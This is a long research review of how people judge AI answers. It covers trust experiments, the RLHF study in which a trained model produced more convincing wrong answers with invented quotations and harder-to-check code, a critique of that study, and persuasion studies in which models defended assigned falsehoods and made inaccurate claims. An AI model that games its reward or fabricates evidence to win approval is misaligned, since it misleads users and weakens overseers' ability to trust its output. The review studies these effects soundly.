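Participants also trusted the AI too little. They saw on screen that it had been right about 76% of the time, and Claude had solved 10 of the 16 puzzles, so people who copied its answers would probably have scored above 49.8%. The surer they were of their first choice, the less often they switched to a conflicting AI answer, from 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level to 35.9% at the highest. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people saw the model's answer before giving their own,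 and they went along with it 82% of the time. How much an answer convinces people may therefore depend on whether they have already committed to another.

Cohen and colleagues then gave 100 other people ten such puzzles each, with the AI right on six. Without AI, participants got 24.6% right. With the AI's answer, either alone or with an explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities, they got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly among the four kinds of help, but with only 20 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

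### When readers can check the reasoning

The same team got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. ChatGPT-5 answered ten questions, six of them correctly, and 80 students saw its answers in one of four forms. Students who saw only the answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw the model's explanation got 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. Students who saw the answer with an explanation by human experts got 55.5%, and those who saw it with the model's probabilities got 47.0%.

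The model's explanations helped students both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Students who saw explanations followed 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the model was wrong, students with explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. The paper doesn't report how often students adopted the wrong answers, so d′ can't be calculated exactly. But students with explanations adopted at most 52.5% of them, so their d′ was at least about 1.17, twice the value for the full traces in the exam-problem study.

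One plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check whether the explanation follows from the passage. With a physics problem, the reader has to take the equations in the explanation on trust, and with a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the written explanation back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues point to a similar match between verbal questions and verbal explanations. They also caution that the studies used different models, tasks and explanations, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

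Palod and colleagues also asked participants, before showing them each answer, whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve it. These groups were small and self-selected, but the gap was wider than any that the explanations produced. Results from readers who can't check an answer therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to an engineer reading about engineering or a doctor reading about medicine (a later section covers explanations of medical answers).

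Participants in these experiments also lost little by making mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat fee, Palod and colleagues offered at most $2 extra, and Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels for each correct answer. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to look the answer up, and usually can. The experiments measure how convincing an answer is on a quick reading. People probably read many chatbot answers that way, but the results are a poor guide to what people do when a wrong answer could hurt them.

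Researchers need wrong answers to measure false acceptance, and with newer models they have to search for them. Cohen and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 on difficult LSAT questions before their experiment and kept a set in which four of the ten answers were wrong. As models improve, researchers will find fewer errors this way, and those that remain may be the kind that readers find hardest to spot. An experiment that used GPT-3.5's mistakes is weak evidence of how well people would catch these errors.

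## An experiment on whether training for human approval makes errors more convincing

In the experiments above, researchers picked a tone or a length and measured its effect. When developers train a model on human feedback, nobody picks the style. Training shifts the model toward whatever earns good ratings, and if raters tend to overlook certain errors, it may shift the model toward those errors too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

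### Three rewards and two tasks

The design separates three scores an answer can get. True correctness is whether the answer agrees with the reference label. The human rating is a person's judgment of the answer, made within a few minutes. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human rating, needed because training involves far more answers than people could rate. Training directly raises only the training reward. If the human rating then goes up and true correctness doesn't, the model has become more convincing without becoming more reliable.

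The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Groups of three to five readers, who had no time limit, had set the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, had to choose one and argue for it.

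They trained it twice, each time with a different reward model, which is a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two answers and pick the better one.

The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts to build a reward model for code, so they based the reward on how people check programs. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (.59) than with true correctness (.49), and nearly as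 strongly as they did with one another (.63).

The reading raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming raters were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. All raters stated their confidence in the model's answer in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities, because their bonus scheme discouraged raters from choosing 50%. Raters didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and no rater judged the same question twice.

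These raters were probably more careful than most. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

### Comparing the same errors

Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if no error had become more convincing.

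Suppose a model starts with 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and raters accept 2 of the obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones. The false acceptance rate is 14 out of 40, or 35%. If training then fixes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the rate rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%. On the 20 questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, the rate stays at 60%.

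The step works especially well for the reading task. Each question has only two options, so when both versions are wrong, they chose the same option and only their arguments differ. Two wrong programs, however, can contain different bugs. The trained model's bugs may be harder to find because its code is harder to follow or because its program is closer to being right, and the false acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

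To get enough shared errors, Wen and colleagues chose 100 questions per task that both versions got wrong, along with 100 that both got right and 50 that only one got right. Each false acceptance rate therefore comes from about 100 questions. The researchers then reweighted the answers to estimate approval, correctness and the share of wrong verdicts for the task as a whole.

### What the raters accepted

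| Task and training reward | Change in approval rate | Raters' wrong verdicts | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Each rate is based on about 100 questions. Assuming one judgment per answer, false acceptance rose by roughly 3.5 standard errors for reading and 2.7 for programming. The share of wrong verdicts rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading cases (p = .003 in both) and for nine of the ten programmers (p = .049). The programming result is less certain because it depends on so few people.

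The table also shows whether raters became more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong. Approved answers are all the answers that raters accept, right or wrong. Wrong verdicts are the wrong answers that raters accept plus the right ones that they reject. If the model's accuracy stays the same, the increase in accepted wrong answers is half the sum of the changes in approved answers and wrong verdicts. To get the increase in accepted right answers, subtract the change in wrong verdicts from the change in approved answers and halve the result.

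After the model was trained, raters accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers per 100 answers, in the order of the table. They accepted about 5 fewer right answers in the first case, 1 more in the second and the same number in programming. Polishing every answer, as in the example in the first section, would raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Here only acceptance of wrong answers rose clearly, so sensitivity fell. After training with the first reward model, raters misjudged more than half of the answers.

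Less effort by the raters doesn't explain this. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but raters' comments suggest that after training its arguments stuck to one option and supported it better. Before training, the made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

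The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied more on testing. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the rater could easily find its mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose far less than it did with training for human approval. This suggests that the choice of reward matters, not just further training. In the reading task, though, the reward depended only on which option the model chose, so it did not reward better arguments, and raters often said they were unsure.

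### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may account for much of the result. Using the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward model, they reproduced the training result, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

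Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not. So in most cases, the model being trained could only guess an answer and then argue for it.

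The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. It couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper doesn't mention this. An appendix table does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, though the code supplied part of it, so few readers would have noticed.

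Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three settings, reading with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the whole story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that can take in longer texts. They also had it reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Training now raised accuracy to between 70% and 72%. (They give the starting point as 49% in one place and 36% in another.)

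This shows that the missing text kept accuracy from rising. Chandna and colleagues also attribute the model's exploitation of its reward entirely to the missing text, but this result doesn't establish that. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell while the reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove that pattern, but the researchers didn't test which.

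They also didn't rerun the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's errors are. A model's wrong answers can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate. Suppose readers accept 65% of right answers throughout, the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2% as in the original study, and accuracy rises from 50% to 72%. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, would then fall from 42% to 30%. Readers would accept fewer wrong answers overall, even though each remaining error would be harder to spot.

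The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A bigger limitation is that the training reward used the same method as the raters. A model rewarded for passing two simple tests will tend to write programs that pass simple tests, including those that raters come up with. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that training against a weak check produces errors that get past it, but little evidence about reward models that learn from human preferences.

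### The reply

In the version of the re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They describe the work as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train under flawed conditions to study what happens. They say the deception was still unintended because they never asked for it, trained on examples of it or explicitly rewarded it. They add that common training software shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They meant withholding the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

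The last argument is only partly convincing. A hurried reader who has the passage can still search it for a quoted sentence, which the reward model could not do. Wen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which says that the effect arises from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasts this with studies that use rewards designed to fail. A commenter on LessWrong notes that later papers cite the experiment as a natural example of misaligned behavior.

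The measurements of the raters are still valid despite these problems. People who didn't know which version they were judging accepted far more of the trained model's errors than the other version's, on the same questions and, in the reading task, for the same wrong option. A bug in training doesn't change what those people believed when they read the arguments, but it does change the explanation for why the trained model's errors were more convincing. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write more convincing errors when its reward can't detect them, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

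Later experiments suggest that the problem can occur even when the judge sees the full text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to win the approval of a weaker AI judge that read the whole math problem and the whole solution. The reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, small models trained on their own approval went from approving 72% of their answers to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Both experiments used AI judges, so they don't show that people would have accepted the same errors.

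### Checking that a right answer was possible

Someone who finds that a model's errors have become more convincing first has to check that the model could have been right. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand of research on AI deception in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, arguing that it often lacks controls for simpler explanations. For a benchmark of credibility, this means checking what was available to the model, the reward model and the rater.

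To check the model's input, the researcher should take the exact text the model receives, after any shortening, and see whether a capable reader or a stronger model can answer from it. Chandna and colleagues used an even simpler test on the programming problems. They added a marker to the end of each description, applied the cut and checked whether the marker was still there. Counting how often the model gives each letter is just as easy, and would have shown that the starting model answered B nearly nine times out of ten.

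A reward model needs to be tested on right and wrong answers whose arguments are equally well written. If its scores have an AUC near 0.5, the model can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and training on those scores can't be expected to improve accuracy. A benchmark that only evaluates finished models can skip this step, but its results can't show that training caused the effects it measures.

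Raters need enough time as well as the right text. The QuALITY passages contain the answers, since readers without a time limit agreed on them. But most people take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and these raters had three. Even before training, more than 40% of their verdicts were wrong. A comparison group that answered the same questions in three minutes, without seeing the model's argument, would show how much the time limit contributed to these errors. If that group did no better than chance, the false acceptance rate would mostly measure how much people trust answers they can't check.

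The timing of a rating matters for the same reason. *RLHS* (2025) tested this in a simulated marketplace. Training on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction while the real value they got fell, and the model learned to claim product features that didn't exist. Training raised the real value when the feedback instead accounted for simulated later consequences.

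## Experiments in which an AI argues for true and false claims in conversation

The raters in the experiments above judged finished text. A chatbot user can also object or ask for evidence and get a reply in seconds. These exchanges give the chatbot more chances to convince the user of a wrong answer, and the user more chances to expose it.

In these experiments, researchers instruct a language model to argue for an assigned position. Participants report how much they agree with a statement, or how sure they are of an answer, before and after exchanging typed messages with the model for a few minutes. The change in their responses measures how persuasive the conversation was.

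The researchers score truth separately from persuasiveness. Political positions have no reference answer to check them against, so the researchers fact-check the claims the AI makes in the conversation. For quiz questions, they know the right answer and decide beforehand whether the AI will argue for it.

### Fact-checking political conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied 76,977 participants in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no conversation about the issue. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more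 persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, so experiments in which people only read AI text may understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

Each model followed one of eight prompts, such as to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive was an instruction to use lots of high-quality facts and evidence, which shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible.

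To check accuracy, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the automatic ones at .84. This shows that the automatic ratings put messages in roughly the right order, but not that the percentages of claims counted as accurate are right. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the largest falls in accuracy occurred in other models.

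Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the most persuasive models followed the prompt that asked for facts. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

Training had mixed effects. In one method, a reward model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one. In another, the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people. The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently.

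| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The percentage of inaccurate claims alone doesn't show how many more claims the persuasive models made. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. Participants in those conversations therefore read roughly three times as many true claims as average (about 15.5 compared with 4.7) and seven times as many false ones (6.6 compared with 0.9).

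### Expert persuaders and the number of claims

The number of claims also seems to explain why AI is more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

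The AI's replies were also longer and faster, averaging 294 words and arriving in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so this result alone can't show which of them mattered.

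The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, covering different kinds of human persuaders and different AI models. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect between groups, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But there were only 13 groups, groups that make more claims usually make more accurate ones too, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims.

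Afterwards, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up." Across individual conversations, these ratings had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Noise in the automatic fact-checks would weaken this correlation, but it would be unlikely to hide a strong one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated to the same degree with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

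### Where the loss of accuracy comes from

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether false claims themselves persuade people or are a side effect of making many claims quickly. When they told a large Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but the persuasive effect didn't rise (it fell by 0.7 points, p = .157). Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They conclude that the evidence favors a side effect. The experimental evidence is weak, because a 2.5-point increase in inaccurate claims is too small to show much about how fabrication affects persuasion.

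The loss of accuracy may instead come from the instruction to supply facts rather than from persuasion. The reward model received no such instruction and picked replies that it predicted would persuade. Those replies contained about one more claim per conversation and were 2.2 points less accurate. Selecting for persuasion therefore lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, but the prompt that asked for facts lowered it by between 10 and 16 points for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

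Imitating persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate, so the loss isn't inevitable. The newer GPT-4o's 12.5-point drop is harder to interpret. The model received the same prompts as the older version, but OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed in training, so the drop may have nothing to do with persuasion.

A cleaner experiment would fix the number of claims and vary how many are true. Costello and colleagues came closest in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), where they told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. Sometimes the model argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the restriction. False claims may therefore account for some of the persuasion when little true evidence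 supports a conclusion, although the restriction may also have changed how much the model had to say.

The restricted model seemed to produce the remaining effect by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. A fact-checker who scored each sentence separately could rate them all as true even though the conversation left people believing something false.

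### Belief change and error

Political experiments estimate how far a conversation changes people's opinions. A ten-point shift toward a housing policy can't be scored as a success or an error, because the policy has no reference label. Fact-checking measures the accuracy of the AI's claims, but it doesn't show which of them participants believed. None of the measures in the first section can be calculated from such data.

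Luettgau and colleagues tested people's political knowledge in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a series of randomized trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Conversations with an AI raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did, across all the models and prompts they tried. An AI that makes some false claims can therefore still leave people better informed overall, depending on what they would have read otherwise.

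Another remedy is to use questions with known answers, which lets researchers count how often people end up wrong. But few people have strong feelings about physics puzzles, so they may change their minds more easily than they would about immigration.

Effect sizes in political studies and quiz experiments aren't comparable. Political studies usually report shifts of 5 to 15 points, while some quiz experiments report more than 40. Part of the difference arises because the AI in many quiz conversations always argued against the participant's answer, so participants had a lot of room to move toward its side, whereas many participants in political studies already agree with the AI's side. Political effects also fade. In the expert study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

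### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) took a ten-question quiz on trivia, common misconceptions and future events, with two options per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer.

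The random draw makes the hit rate and the false acceptance rate easy to calculate. The hit rate is the accuracy of quiz takers whose persuader argued for the right answer. The false acceptance rate is 100% minus the accuracy of those whose persuader argued for the wrong one. As a baseline, people working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%.

| Persuader | Accuracy, persuader argued for right answer | Accuracy, persuader argued for wrong answer | Average | d′ | c |
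|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Talking with a persuader made people more likely to accept the persuader's answer, but no better at judging whether it was right. Sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same in all three rows of the table, and only the criterion (c) changes. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and it reduced people's accuracy as much in the wrong cases as it improved it in the right ones. Length and polish had the same effect in finished text, shifting the criterion but not sensitivity.

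An inconsistency in the paper affects these figures. It reports that when Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose that answer 88.6% of the time but were accurate 82.4% of the time, and these two rates should be equal. The questions about future events may explain the difference, since nobody could know their answers during the quiz. Using the paper's rates of agreement instead of accuracy raises d′ to about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for human persuaders, so the two remain close.

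Liu and colleagues looked for features of Claude's language that could explain its advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words expressing extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally." In their statistical model, only the certainty words explained a clear part of the advantage. The expert study also tested this idea, but found that the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and was still more persuasive. Both analyses are correlational, so neither shows how expressing certainty itself affects persuasion.

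A second model, DeepSeek v3, misled people about as badly. On a somewhat different set of questions, people answered 75.3% correctly when working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

### What people learn from an assistant's record

The quiz takers dealt with a persuader that was right about half the time. People who use the same chatbot every day might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments.

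Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

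The first three experiments, with 671 students in all, used GPT-4.5. The fourth used GPT-5 and recruited adults online. In the first, third and fourth experiments, some or all participants learned the right answer after every conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Switched: assistant always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
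| 2, no feedback | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | One they were sure of and had right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | One they were sure of and had right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, with feedback | One they were sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, whether the assistant had been wrong or right four times in a row made no clear difference to how often it persuaded people. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance (p = .351). With feedback, people became much more wary of the assistant that kept being wrong, but most of those who were unsure of the answer were still persuaded.

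In the final conversation of the third experiment, every assistant argued for a wrong answer against someone who was confident and correct. The 67% is therefore the rate at which people accepted a false claim from an assistant that had been reliable until then. Without feedback the rate was 38%, roughly three standard errors lower, so confirming that the assistant had been right four times made people more likely to believe its first error.

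Feedback taught people about the source rather than its arguments. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. Participants who got feedback followed the hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but people adjusted to the source's track record in much the same way.

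Even with feedback, people may be unable to judge each case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), participants learned after every choice whether they had been correct, but explanations attached to individual AI predictions still made them rely more on those predictions, whether right or wrong.

Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won over more than 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any record, while human persuaders won over more than 50%. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% with a perfect record and 55% with a mixed one. A perfect record barely helped human persuaders, who persuaded 51% with one and 45% with a mixed record. Many of them knew little about the questions, and people may give an advisor less credit for being right when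 the explanation is poor.

People's ratings of the assistant didn't match how readily they followed its advice. In the first experiment, 61% of participants whose assistant was always wrong took its advice in the final conversation, but the group afterwards rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In the second, participants rated the assistant that had always been right as making fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally. A benchmark based only on how reliable a model seemed to people would have missed this mismatch.

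Warnings take less effort than feedback to make people cautious, but they make people distrust right answers as well as wrong ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by 28%. Because ChatGPT was arguing against a mistaken belief, the added distrust left people less accurate.

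Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and each participant had five short conversations with the assistant on one day. People rarely get such clear feedback outside an experiment, since someone who takes career or diet advice may wait years for the outcome and never learn whether the advice caused it.

### When the truth had an advantage

A right answer should be easier to defend than a wrong one, because a wrong one has to contradict something. Jones and colleagues tested this on 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant, who couldn't have told from the model's record whether it was right. Models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for the wrong one.

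Nearly all of that advantage came from participants who were already confident. The statistical model predicts a difference between true and false arguments of about one percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure. Confidence mainly made people harder to talk out of correct answers. As it rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of talking someone out of a wrong one fell only from 83% to 77%.

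Conversation also seems to be necessary for true claims to persuade more than false ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints persuaded 25% when right and 32% when wrong. Discussion can expose a contradiction, though the assistant's earlier record may also have influenced people in these conversations.

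Some wrong answers were hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, the models gave up in 8% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in 1 of 1,467 when defending a right one. Without the conversations in which a model gave up, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance (p = .053), but the link with confidence remains.

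In the fourth experiment, arguing for the right answer helped human persuaders more clearly than it helped GPT-5. People succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gaps of 32 and 15 points don't differ significantly. If the pattern is real, one explanation is that a skilled arguer can make either side sound good.

The advantage is of limited use to people looking something up, since they usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

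### Assigned falsehoods and honest mistakes

In the quiz experiments, researchers assigned the models wrong answers to defend. Jones and colleagues' models could have answered the questions correctly, but the researchers told them to argue for the other option as persuasively as possible and allowed them to use false information. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake, by contrast, is trying to give the right answer.

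A falsehood that a model is assigned to defend could be more convincing than an honest mistake because the model is arguing to win. The models in these experiments made false statements in 94% of conversations when they defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they defended a right one. An honest mistake may rest on a single slip in an otherwise correct explanation, with no effort to persuade.

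There are also reasons to expect honest mistakes to be more convincing than assigned falsehoods. A model sometimes gives up defending an assigned falsehood, which may be because it would otherwise give a different answer. It has no such conflict when it is honestly wrong. Honest mistakes also tend to occur on hard questions, where readers are likely to be unsure too, and unsure people were as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one.

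The best evidence on this comes from the human persuaders, who had answered every question themselves before arguing about it. They succeeded 43% of the time when defending a wrong answer they had chosen, and 26% of the time when defending a wrong answer they had rejected. Each figure comes from only about 30 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance, and language models may not behave as people do.

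Participants who got feedback in the first experiment knew that the assistant was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether the cause was honest error or deliberate instruction. They rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). To measure how often people believe honest mistakes, researchers would have to find questions that a model gets wrong without being told to, as Steyvers and colleagues did for written answers, and then let people discuss those questions with the model without instructing it to persuade them. The quiz experiments didn't do this, so their false acceptance rates don't measure how often people believe a chatbot's ordinary errors.

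## Votes in public model comparisons, and adjusting them for length and formatting

Public voting sites, known as arenas, collect people's reactions to answers that models give to real users' questions without being told what to argue. This is the most ordinary case, and the persuasion experiments left it out. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models side by side. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. The site uses the votes to rank the models.

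The best-known site, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It now has more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

A vote records less than the accept-or-reject verdicts in the earlier sections. Someone can prefer one of two answers while believing neither, so votes don't give an approval rate. They also have no reference labels, so they can't give a hit rate or a false acceptance rate. But votes show which features of an answer correlate with winning, and several arenas use this to adjust their rankings for length and formatting.

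### From votes to a ranking

A model's share of wins is a poor score because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s, a positive number, and assumes that A beats B with probability

P(A wins) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

The odds that A beats B are then s_A ÷ s_B. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C two times out of three, they are 2 to 1. The model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, or an 86% chance that A wins, even if the two have never been compared directly.

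It is easier to work with β, the natural logarithm of s, because ratios become differences:

log odds that A wins = β_A − β_B

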